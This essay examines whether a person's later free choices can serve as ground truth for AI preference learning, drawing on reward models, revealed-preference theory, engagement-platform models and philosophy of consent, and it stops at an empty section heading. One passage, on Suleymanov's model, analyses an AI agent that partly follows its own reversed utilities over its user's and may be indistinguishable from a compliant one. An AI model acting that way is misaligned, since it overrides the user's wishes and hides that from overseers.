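# Later free choices as ground truth for AI preference learning

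## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from their behaviour or answers so that it can act on the result. A music service does this when it chooses the next song based on which songs a listener skipped. Companies that build chat assistants do it when they pay people to compare pairs of answers and then train the assistant towards the answers those people favoured. Nobody can observe a want directly, so the people who build such systems need something to check the system's inferences against. One proposal is to check them against what the person later chooses when free to choose otherwise.

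A hypothetical reading app offers long essays and short video clips. When a new user signs up, she sees ten pairs, each with an essay and a clip, and chooses which she would rather have. She picks the essay eight times. The app infers that she wants long essays and arranges her home screen accordingly. Some weeks later, she sees essays and clips side by side on twenty evenings and opens an essay on six of those evenings. These later choices raise the question of whether the app's inference was wrong.

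### From comparisons to a reward model

In 1952 Bradley and Terry published what is still the usual formula for turning such picks into a prediction. Each option gets a score, written *r*, and the probability that a person picks option A over option B depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. The user took the essay eight times in ten, so the best gap between the two scores is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), which yields a probability of 0.8. Equal scores would yield 0.5, and a gap of 3 would yield about 0.95. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 101.39 and 100 fit her picks exactly as well as scores of 1.39 and 0. An essay's score therefore doesn't measure how much good the essay does her.

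A reward model does the same job for text. Labelers, the people who compare or rate AI outputs, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a neural network whose scores make those judgements as probable as possible under the formula. The network computes a score from the text itself, so it can also score answers that no labeler has read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a chain of assumptions: people have preferences about the outputs, the comparison task reveals those preferences, and the reward model can learn them from the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues think researchers have put enormous effort into the end of that chain and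 much less into its beginning.

Many things go into the one number. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labeler's psychology, culture and interface. The formula also assumes a theory of human error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the more general version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the person's expected utility from it. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model treats mistakes as random slips that are most common when the options are close in value. If a user tends to tap whatever is at the top of the screen,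 the model will count that systematic bias as something she wants.

### Checking the inference against a later choice

Developers commonly test a reward model by holding some comparisons back from training and counting how many it predicts correctly. Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the reward model to classify comparisons but care about the behaviour of the model they train with it. Another check is to ask people whether a model has described their preferences accurately. In the main experiments of *From Weights to Words* (2026), about 900 people made choices about moral dilemmas or films and then judged a profile that a model had inferred from those choices. The profile listed the five considerations with the most positive weight and the five with the most negative. Participants also rated how accurately the model had predicted a further choice.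 Asking people is easy, but they may well approve of a flattering profile even if it is inaccurate.

The proposal tests a system's inference about what a person wants against the person's later choice, rather than against a verdict. The person must choose among real alternatives, with adequate information and without pressure or manipulation, and the inference counts as correct to the extent that it predicted the choice. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran almost exactly this procedure. Their subjects chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent then received the choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted what the subject would do in 13 new pairs. The subjects' own choices in the new pairs "serve as the ground truth for evaluating AI agent predictions", and each agent's score is the share it predicted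 correctly. The experimenters did not tell subjects that their choices would be used this way, in case they tried to match their earlier instructions.

The session lasted 27 minutes on average, so "later" there meant minutes, which is enough to ensure that the agent had not already seen the answers. Economists have another reason for waiting. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, argue that choices made after long experience reveal more about a person's true interests than first attempts do. Their best evidence comes from credit cards. New account holders pay four times as much in fees as those who have held their accounts for at least four years, and each fee a holder pays lowers the chance of paying the same fee the next month by a third. The newcomers' higher fees probably reflect inexperience rather than a preference for paying late. However, the argument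 applies to stationary environments, where the same problem keeps coming back, so it is a poor fit for a screen that an app rearranges every evening.

A "free" choice is harder to define. Beshears and colleagues name five circumstances in which people's choices tend to diverge from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. As an example of passive choice, between 25% and 43% of employees at four companies had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up for it, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. Every employee was formally free under both rules. The proposal therefore needs more than a reading-app user's ability to close the clip. Both options would have to take equal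 effort to choose, with nothing playing by default, and she would have to know from experience what each is like. Nobody would be pressing her, the clips would have no addictive hold on her, and no one would have designed the screen to steer her. These conditions are all matters of degree, and a log of taps records hardly any of them.

### Evidence, benchmark or definition

People who propose checking an inference against later choices can mean different things by it, and much of the disagreement over the proposal comes from confusing them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sorted out a similar confusion about mental tests. It began with a common case, in which an investigator gives a test, later obtains an independent measure of what he wants to predict, and computes the correlation. An employer who uses a block-sorting test, for example, only wants to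 know who will do well at the job. The later measure is then a benchmark. If the company behind the reading app only wants to know what the user will open, her twenty evenings are also a benchmark. The app's model implied she would open about sixteen essays and she opened six, so the prediction was bad.

A stronger position defines what she values by her later choice. On that view, she prefers clips, her answers at sign-up were mistaken or out of date, and there is no further fact about her values for the app to get right. This is close to the doctrine of revealed preference in economics, which infers people's preferences from what they choose rather than what they say. Beshears and colleagues note that economists usually treat such preferences as the person's true interests.

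The most cautious way to use a later choice is to treat it as one piece of evidence among several. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which was tested by comparing churchgoers' scores with other people's. Attendance did not define the attitude, since people go to church for many reasons, but there would have been serious doubt about the questionnaire if churchgoers had scored no higher. Ghafouri and colleagues also treat choice as one kind of evidence among several. They list four marks of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, it stays the same when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person actually chooses, and it fits with the person's related attitudes.

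The three uses lead to different conclusions when a prediction and a later choice disagree. If the later choice is a benchmark or a definition, the prediction counts as wrong. If the choice is only evidence, the prediction may still be right. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures fail to correlate, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of what both were supposed to measure. A measure can even replace the benchmark it was first tested against. People first judged thermometers by whether the mercury rose when things felt hotter, and later came to trust the mercury over their skin. An engineer who reports that a model predicts 74% of later choices may therefore not disagree with a philosopher who denies that late-night viewing shows what anyone cares about, because the engineer needs a benchmark and the philosopher is rejecting a definition.

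### Five assumptions

Five assumptions must be true for her opening six essays in twenty evenings to show that the app was wrong about what she values.

The proposal assumes that her choices reflect her values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that choices also result from impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fashion, and that a record of choices doesn't show which of these was the cause. The data look the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because other people expect it. There are also formal limits on what anyone can deduce about values from choices alone.

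The later choice has to measure the same thing that the app inferred. Suppose that every essay in the sign-up pairs was about history and every clip was about sport. Her eight picks would then fit a taste for history as well as a taste for length, and an evening with essays on sport would test the wrong hypothesis. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses options that each couple a value with a shallow preference in this way, to find out which of the two a model carries over to new cases. The basis for her choices may also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the comparisons labelers make in RLHF are mostly judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well an answer follows its instructions, rather than reports of what the labelers want for themselves. The user may likewise have picked the better item of its kind at sign-up, then chosen in the evening by how tired she was.

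The choice has to be free, in the demanding sense given above.

The proposal also assumes that a person's later choice has some authority over her earlier one. A calculation by Beshears and colleagues shows why coming later is not enough. Suppose an activity takes 4 units of effort now and brings 6 units of benefit afterwards, and a person gives everything that is not immediate half its weight. In advance, the activity is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, so she plans to do it. When the moment arrives, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't. If the activity is reading a long essay, the plan and the refusal can both be free and fully informed, and timing alone is no reason to trust the refusal over the plan. A related difficulty arises when preferences change over months. If the user has simply learned more about what she likes, her later choice is better informed and deserves more weight. But Zhi-Xuan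 and colleagues point out that a person may also drift, take up a new way of life, or adapt to poor surroundings, and her new preferences are then no more informed than the old ones.

Finally, the system must not have shaped the choice. The app selected what the user saw for weeks. If it had shown her almost nothing but essays, she might have got into the habit of reading them and opened one on sixteen evenings. The app would then have received a perfect score, even though it had helped create her taste for essays.

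How many of these assumptions someone needs depends on how they use later choices. Predicting taps does not require the link to values, the later self's authority, or even free choices, provided that the conditions stay the same. Defining value by later choices makes the first assumption true by stipulation but depends fully on the other four. Treating later choices as evidence of value requires only that the assumptions hold often enough to make a choice informative, and that we have some idea of when they fail. Before looking at any data, this third use seems the most defensible, though it also offers the least.

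### The person's last word

The proposal's main attraction is that it takes the final decision away from the designer. Whoever builds the reading app may think essays improve people, or may earn more from clips, and either could influence an inference about what the user "really" wants. A later choice lets her overrule that inference without having to argue. Beshears and colleagues document many savings mistakes, yet they write that if they had to choose, they would take consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". Later choices also keep providing new information after deployment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that standard preference training uses a signal fixed at data collection, so a deployed model keeps serving the preferences recorded then while its users change.

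The proposal still relies on the designer's judgement, because somebody has to decide which choices count as free. Economists face the same problem when they set aside choices made under addiction or without full information. Edelman and colleagues argue that the choices themselves do not settle what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice, so the economist has to bring in a judgement about human flourishing from outside. If the app's makers discard the user's late-night clips as compulsive and keep her Sunday essays, they regain most of the power that the proposal was meant to remove. If they discard nothing, clips she watched because of autoplay also count as evidence of her preferences. Publishing a rule for exclusions before they see the choices would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to write the rule.

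The larger dispute is over what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment. They describe it as four theses: human behaviour is roughly the maximisation of satisfied preferences; rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard; an AI system serves one person well when it satisfies her preferences as far as possible; and it serves many people well when it does the same for their preferences added together. The approach is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% did not define values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. They drew the sample from works citing four well-known papers, most of them about training on human preferences, which must raise the second figure. They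 also report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time, so the 53% figure deserves little weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' central objection is that a preference contains too little information to play this role. Formally, it is an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement. People construct these orderings from their reasons and values, and without knowing the reasons, nobody can tell how a preference should extend to a new case. Sometimes the reasons do not yield an ordering, as when someone must choose between political freedom with a severe risk of poverty and material security without political freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. For a general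 assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who does not presume certainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, and lets her values change without manipulating them.

This is a strong objection to defining value by later choices, but those choices can still serve as evidence of value, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe elicited preferences as information about what people care about. A drawback of their remedy is that a negotiation, rather than the individual, has the final say. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would give the individual even less say. It also rejects preferentism, but argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage a society, and that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes a minimum set of properties that no system may violate, whatever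 its users prefer, with wide freedom beyond those requirements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do allow preference matching in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration against another. The user's choice of what to open tonight is probably of that kind, but what she would like to have read by the end of the year probably isn't. The app influences both each time it arranges her screen.

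## What can be deduced about values from choices

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on observed purchases alone. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, describes this as a bold move against the doctrine of the time, which began from a person's inner ranking of goods. Samuelson began from a condition on behaviour, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys A when she could have afforded B, she must not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. Economists later extended the condition to chains, so that if her purchases put A above B and B above C, they must not put C above A. A shopper who satisfies the extended condition behaves as if she were maximising some fixed utility function, and an economist can use her past purchases to narrow down what she will buy in future.

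The reading-app user would fail this test if she took an essay over a clip, a clip over a podcast and a podcast over an essay, because no ranking fits those choices. But passing shows only that her choices are consistent, and someone who compulsively opens a clip every evening also passes. Samuelson warned at the end of the 1938 paper that nothing in it touched on welfare economics, the study of whether people are better or worse off. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise finds no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system does, and adds that they are reliable only for choices people face in real life.

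From the 1970s onwards, Amartya Sen raised two objections to inferring preferences from choices. The first was that people sometimes act out of what Sen called commitment, choosing an option because they think it is right even though they expect it to leave them worse off. A user who reads a long report on a famine out of duty reveals something about her values, but her choice doesn't show that she enjoyed reading it. The second was that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person was trying to do. For example, a polite dinner guest takes nothing if one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding the second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which looks inconsistent unless you know that she thinks it is rude to take the last one.

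### One record, opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the stronger result that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. A reward function, *R*, represents what a person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, so it includes her skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and a pair (*p*, *R*) fits if *p* applied to *R* produces it. Any reward function can be made to fit by pairing it with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

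Suppose a user sees a clip and an essay side by side every evening and always opens the clip.

| What she values | How she chooses | What she opens |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | She takes the option she values more | The clip |
| Essays | She takes the option she values less | The clip |
| Neither | She opens clips from habit, whatever she values | The clip |

The second row is absurd as a description of someone's whole life, though less absurd as a description of a tired person at midnight.

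The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, because it multiplies β, the reliability of her choices, by the gap in value between the options. Suppose the user opened clips on fourteen of twenty evenings and an essay on the other six. The product that best fits this record is the natural logarithm of 14/6, or about 0.85. A β of 1 fits if clips are worth 0.85 more to her than essays, and a β of 0.1 fits if they are worth 8.5 more. A β of −1 also fits, if essays are worth 0.85 more than clips. Developers exclude that last case by assuming β is positive.

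Two thousand more evenings would give a more precise estimate of the product, but they would not separate its two factors. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. Such an observer could score perfectly on the later-choice test and still conclude that she wants the opposite of what she does want. Later choices help only if someone also assumes that her errors change in a known way, for example that they shrink with experience, as Beshears and colleagues argue using evidence from credit card fees.

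Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices does not reliably identify her values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A person who always picks what she values less seems contrived, but the program for her is almost as short as the program for someone with the opposite wants who picks what she values more. Given a program for one pair of wants and planner, a programmer needs only two minus signs to write the opposite pair: one reverses the wants, and the other makes the planner reverse them back. The shortest explanations are empty ones, such as that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, or that she wants to do whatever she does and so never makes a mistake. An explanation that most people would accept has to be longer, because it must specify her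 biases. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include the size of the effect, and which goods and people it applied to.

The one-line theorem is beyond dispute, but the result about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fails in some artificial ones. They call the claim that sensible explanations are longer a conjecture, and support it with arguments about human psychology.

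### What an assumption can add

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, combined with enough data, would be enough to work out the rest.

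A very modest assumption, that the user's choices match her values more often than not, removes the worst error. Her fourteen choices of clips then count as evidence that she values clips more than the alternative. Most people would accept this assumption about her choices in general, but whether it holds for her late-night choices is the point in dispute, so applying it to those choices begs the question. It would be safer to assume that she chooses well in a few favourable conditions, such as a free morning with both options in front of her, and use those choices to estimate how often she errs elsewhere.

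Stronger deductions are possible if choices are assumed to follow the Luce rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is its utility divided by the total utility of everything on the menu. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula in another notation. The rule implies that adding a third option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) uses the rule to study whose preferences an AI agent follows when it chooses on someone's behalf. In the model, the agent copies the person's choice behaviour with probability α, called compliance, and otherwise follows its own utilities. Each set of choices follows the Luce rule, but a mixture of two different sets of utilities generally doesn't keep the ratio constant, so the mixture can be detected.

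Suleymanov gives an example with three options, *x*, *y* and *z*. Offered all three, the agent picks each a third of the time and looks indifferent. Offered only *x* and *y*, it picks them in the ratio 7:8 instead of 1:1. The person's own choices give the three options utilities in the ratio 3:2:1. From these figures, Suleymanov calculates that α is one half and that the agent's own utilities are in the ratio 1:2:3, the reverse of the person's ranking.

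When an analyst observes both sets of choices and they differ, the analyst can use the model to infer α and both sets of utilities, apart from their scale. If the two sets of choices are identical, the analyst cannot tell an agent that shares the person's preferences from one that merely complies with them. If the analyst sees only the agent's choices, and there are at least four options, the analyst can generally infer the two sets of utilities but cannot tell which belongs to the person, because swapping them and replacing α with 1 − α produces the same data.

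These results are useful for judging whether an agent chooses as its user would. They are little help in judging whether the user chooses well, because under the Luce rule her utilities are just her choice frequencies, compulsive choices included. Sen's dinner guest would also break the rule, since adding a second apple changes the guest's relative chances of taking an apple or nothing. Suleymanov points out that an experimenter can generate the "human" choices artificially so that they obey the rule. This makes the test valid for an artificial person but doesn't show how well it works with a real one.

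### Deciding which choices count

Another approach restricts which choices count instead of modelling error. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that *x* is better for a person than *y* only if, roughly, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. They show that under weak assumptions this relation contains no cycles, so economists can use it to assess welfare. It also ranks the most pairs of options among all criteria that never overrule a choice. Bernheim later explained that the framework defines welfare by choice, rather than by well-being or any underlying objective. It is therefore a careful version of the position that later choices define value.

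The criterion often leaves two options unranked. The user could choose either option on all twenty evenings and chose each at least once, so neither counts as better. Longer records make this outcome more likely, because a single odd evening is enough to remove the ranking. If she picks clips with 95% probability each evening, the chance that she picks them every time is 36% over twenty evenings and below 1% over a hundred.

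To get an answer, an analyst can narrow what economists call the welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations whose choices are used to judge welfare. Suppose the user opened all fourteen clips after eleven at night and all six essays earlier in the evening. An analyst who excludes late nights will conclude that essays are better for her. Another analyst could apply the criterion just as correctly but exclude the earlier hours, because the user was reading for a course and had little choice, and conclude that clips are better.

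The proposal to check AI systems against later free choices depends on which choices count as "unconstrained", since excluding some can decide the result. As Edelman and colleagues argue, the choices themselves cannot set that limit. Outside evidence can settle some cases. If a misleading label made the user think a clip was an essay, few people would count that choice. Tiredness is harder to rule on, because a tired user who picks a clip at midnight knows what it is, and somebody has to judge whether the choice is still hers in the relevant sense.

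An outside auditor would have less of a stake in that judgement than the app's designers, but would know less about her life. The user herself seems to have the best claim to make it, and she could tell the app in advance to ignore whatever she opens after eleven. But that instruction is itself a choice about which of her other choices should count, and an analyst still needs a reason to give it more weight than her choices to watch the clips.

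### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how an online platform can mistake what users choose for what they want. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loved the chips, when she was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in the model aims solely to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

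A user in this model sees one item after another. Her reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until she has had enough. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. By staying for an item, she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. With probability *p*, the item she has just seen appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

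A session then has two phases. While she still wants to be there, she sees 1/(1−*q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self keeps her for another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and she loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

$$\text{session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{utility}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the utility would be negative, her reflective self does not visit. The table below evaluates these formulas at *v* = 2. The utility column is for a user with *W* = 1. The last column assumes that users have different alternatives, with *W* spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.

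| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility | Users who visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 78% |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 41% |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The last two kinds of content produce sessions of the same average length, but the user gets nine times as much from one as from the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until *p* reaches 5/6, where her utility is zero. Beyond that, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises time spent always leaves the user with zero utility.

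A user's decision to visit is more informative than the time she spends because her reflective self makes that decision, taking into account the time she expects to lose. Opening another item shows only that one of her two selves kept going. In the table, sessions grow from five items to nine as the original content becomes very moreish, while the share of users who visit falls from 100% to 41%. The platform would seem to have improved if it were judged only by the sessions of users who visited.

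This inference works only if the reflective self decides whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues mention clips embedded in other sites, which draw people in before they have decided anything, and a phone notification may have a similar effect. The user must also predict fairly accurately what a visit will do to her. Even then, a visit shows only that she expects some gain, possibly a very small one. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the platform could not have learned it from behaviour.

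In the model, maximising time spent comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. But time and utility can diverge even without impulse, as when a platform serves a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed one short one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. In the model, the difference between that answer and the actual session length is *p*/(1−*p*), so a survey could measure moreishness, which session length alone could not.

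### Anchoring value to one signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give the most exact version of the proposal in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each item and use an "anchor variable", an observed act for which the designer already knows, or assumes, the probability that the user valued the item. Working at Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button on notifications as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

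The reading app could do something similar with a "fewer like this" button. Suppose users value half of all items, never press the button on an item they value, and press it on 2% of items overall. They therefore press it on 4% of the items they do not value. Suppose they press it on only 1% of the items they lingered over. Since 1% is a quarter of 4%, about a quarter of those items were unwanted and three quarters were valued. The app can use this to estimate how much lingering indicates value without asking users.

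The calculation requires that people who lingered over an unwanted item are as likely to press the button as people who did not. This can fail when people open items. Suppose users press the button on 3% of the items they open. The same calculation would imply that three quarters of opened items were unwanted. But people often have to open something to find out that they dislike it. If they press the button on 12% of the unwanted items they open, then only a quarter of opened items were unwanted.

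Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They fitted their model to three days of interactions with Twitter notifications, starting from a 50% chance that a user valued any given one. In an early version, a click lowered that chance to 32%. They realised that users were more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see it first. Once they added that link to the model, with the data unchanged, a click raised the chance to 65% and a reply raised it to 93%.

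Their method rests on three stated assumptions about the anchor. The act must carry information about value whatever else the user did, no other behaviour in the model may depend on it, and once the user has pressed the button, the steps that led there must add no information about value. To estimate one remaining quantity, the researchers also assumed that users valued half of the notifications an algorithm had selected and none of those sent at random. It can hardly be literally true that users valued none of the random notifications, and the researchers describe this part of the method as a rough heuristic.

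The choice of anchor matters most, because every other estimate depends on it. Milli and colleagues doubted that Twitter's "Favorite" button was a good anchor, because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They recommend studying why people press a button before relying on it. Their own evaluation checked whether the results looked sensible, for instance whether a retweet counted for more than a click. This tests the model's internal logic, and a model with a bad anchor might still pass. Milli and colleagues suggest comparing the results with surveys, and revising the measure if more users complain or leave after the platform adopts it.

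A later free choice could also serve as an anchor. If a user saves an essay on Friday and goes back to it on Sunday morning, the app might assume a 95% chance that she values it. Stating the assumption as a number makes it easier for other people to dispute than calling the choice "ground truth".

### Choices as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, and give no single act this special role. For each hypothesis about what the person wants, every option has a likelihood, which is the probability that she would choose it if the hypothesis were true. They calculate the likelihoods with the Boltzmann formula, and the robot then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot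 should infer that she preferred it to stop. An anchor such as Twitter's button is an extreme case, in which the likelihood of pressing is zero if the user values the item.

This approach can combine many kinds of behaviour and treat some as more reliable than others by giving each its own β. It also requires the designer to specify what the options were. If the essay was below the edge of the screen, the user did not choose the clip over it, and an app that counts the essay as an option will learn a preference she never expressed. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, a robot may infer her preferences less accurately than a designer could have specified them by hand.

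The reading app shows how much depends on the likelihoods. Suppose there are only two kinds of user, those who value clips and those who value essays, and the app begins by thinking them equally likely. People who value clips pick a clip 90% of the time. People who value essays pick a clip 40% of the time, because they are sometimes tired. After the user picks one clip, the probability that she values clips is

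$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4}=0.69$$

Choosing the clip raises the app's estimate that the user values clips from 50% to 69%, well short of certainty. Now suppose the evening screen is so tempting that people who value essays pick a clip 85% of the time. The same calculation then gives 51%, so the choice provides almost no evidence about what the user values.

More evenings do not necessarily help. The full record has fourteen clips and six essays. With the 40% figure, the probability that she values clips is 65% after all twenty evenings, slightly lower than after one clip, because someone who picks clips 90% of the time would rarely open six essays. With the 85% figure, the probability falls to 16%. Under that figure, even someone who values essays would open only about three in twenty evenings, so opening six suggests that she values them.

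The calculation treats each evening as separate evidence. If most of the clips came from one bad week at work, or from a habit that formed early on, fourteen of them are much weaker evidence than fourteen independent choices. The result depends most on whether people who value essays pick clips 40% or 85% of the time, and recording more of her choices would not show which rate is right. To estimate that rate, the app would need a group of users whose values it already knew from another source.

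## Philosophical arguments about the authority of the later self

People who trust a later choice over an earlier inference usually argue that experience makes someone a better judge of what she wants. On this view, the reading-app user has more experience when she chooses on her twenty evenings than she had at sign-up, so her later choices correct whatever the app inferred from her earlier ones.

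Each step has exceptions. If the app has shown her mostly clips for weeks, she knows a lot about clips but no more about essays than before. Experience can also damage judgement. Someone addicted to a drug has plenty of recent, first-hand experience of it, but few people would treat the choice to take another dose as a considered judgement. Even a well-informed later choice may reflect a change in what she wants, in which case the app's inference was true when it was made. An engineer who counts every mismatch as an error would then rewrite the sign-up questions, when the fault was that the model never updated.

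### Consent given afterwards

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about paternalism since the 1970s. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin uses the word for interfering with a person's liberty for that person's own good. He describes a parent's paternalism as a wager that the child will later recognise the restriction as wise, and calls this later approval "future-oriented consent". Hiding clips from an app's user because the app predicts she will be grateful is the same kind of wager.

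Dworkin's cases about adults sometimes favour the earlier self and sometimes the later one. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he asks for release while the Sirens are singing. The crew should obey the earlier order, because Odysseus gave it to guard against this change of mind. Dworkin also considers a driver who knows the risks but thinks that fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. He suspects that this driver is weighing things irrationally, partly because after a serious accident the driver would admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad. Dworkin gives the later judgement more weight here, but it comes from one of the few drivers who crash. The many who never crash could be glad that they had avoided the inconvenience.

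Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) extended Dworkin's brief remark into a theory based on actual consent. According to Phipps-Morgan's *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012), Carter holds that people can give up their right against interference beforehand or afterwards. Consent afterwards counts if the person gives it explicitly, or would be disposed to give it when asked or on learning a relevant fact. John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge fits this well. A passer-by has no time to shout a warning, so he drags a stranger back, and the stranger agrees as soon as he hears that the bridge was about to collapse.

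One objection is that the interference may itself produce the consent. A kidnapper who brainwashed his victim into approving of the kidnapping would meet a requirement of later consent alone. Carter therefore requires that the consent not result from the interference, so nobody may secure it by brainwashing the person, distorting her desires or beliefs, or withholding relevant information. The proposal to check AI systems against later choices likewise requires that the system not have shaped the choice.

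The restriction is hard to apply. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, points out that ordinary parents also instil the values by which their grown children approve of their upbringing. Chwang thinks brainwashing differs in how it instils values, since it bypasses a person's own reasoning, but admits to leaving the details "nebulous". A month of selected clips falls somewhere in between, because the user can still reason but nobody has persuaded her of anything.

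Other critics reject the idea of subsequent consent. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that the purpose of consent is to permit an act in advance. Gunderson borrows an example from Tziporah Kasachkoff: approving of a theft afterwards does not turn it into a loan. Chwang replies that consenting is different from approving. If a prankster throws your bag into a river and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it, you may be glad he did it and still demand compensation. Consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up that demand. This makes subsequent consent coherent, but weaker evidence of what someone wants. As Chwang notes, people consent to restaurants they would rather not go to, and a user may likewise not mind her clips even if she doesn't want them.

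Kasachkoff also asked what should happen if a person approves, then regrets, then approves again. Chwang answers that the same puzzle arises with consent given in advance, and that the most recent opinion does not always take priority. If someone refuses while sober and agrees a day later while drunk, the refusal counts for more. But it is not always clear that the more lucid opinion should take priority. Chwang imagines a creature who enjoys wearing a red hat all his life, except during five lucid minutes when he finds it demeaning and forbids anyone to let him wear it again. Chwang has no strong intuition about whether others should obey.

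Later disapproval can matter even if it does not show that the earlier decision was wrong. In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a person on a bridge is rescued and then condemns his rescuer. The first rescue was still justified because the rescuer could not have known he would object, but a second would not be. An app might likewise stop acting on its prediction after an unexpected choice, without determining whether the prediction was a mistake.

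### Being glad afterwards

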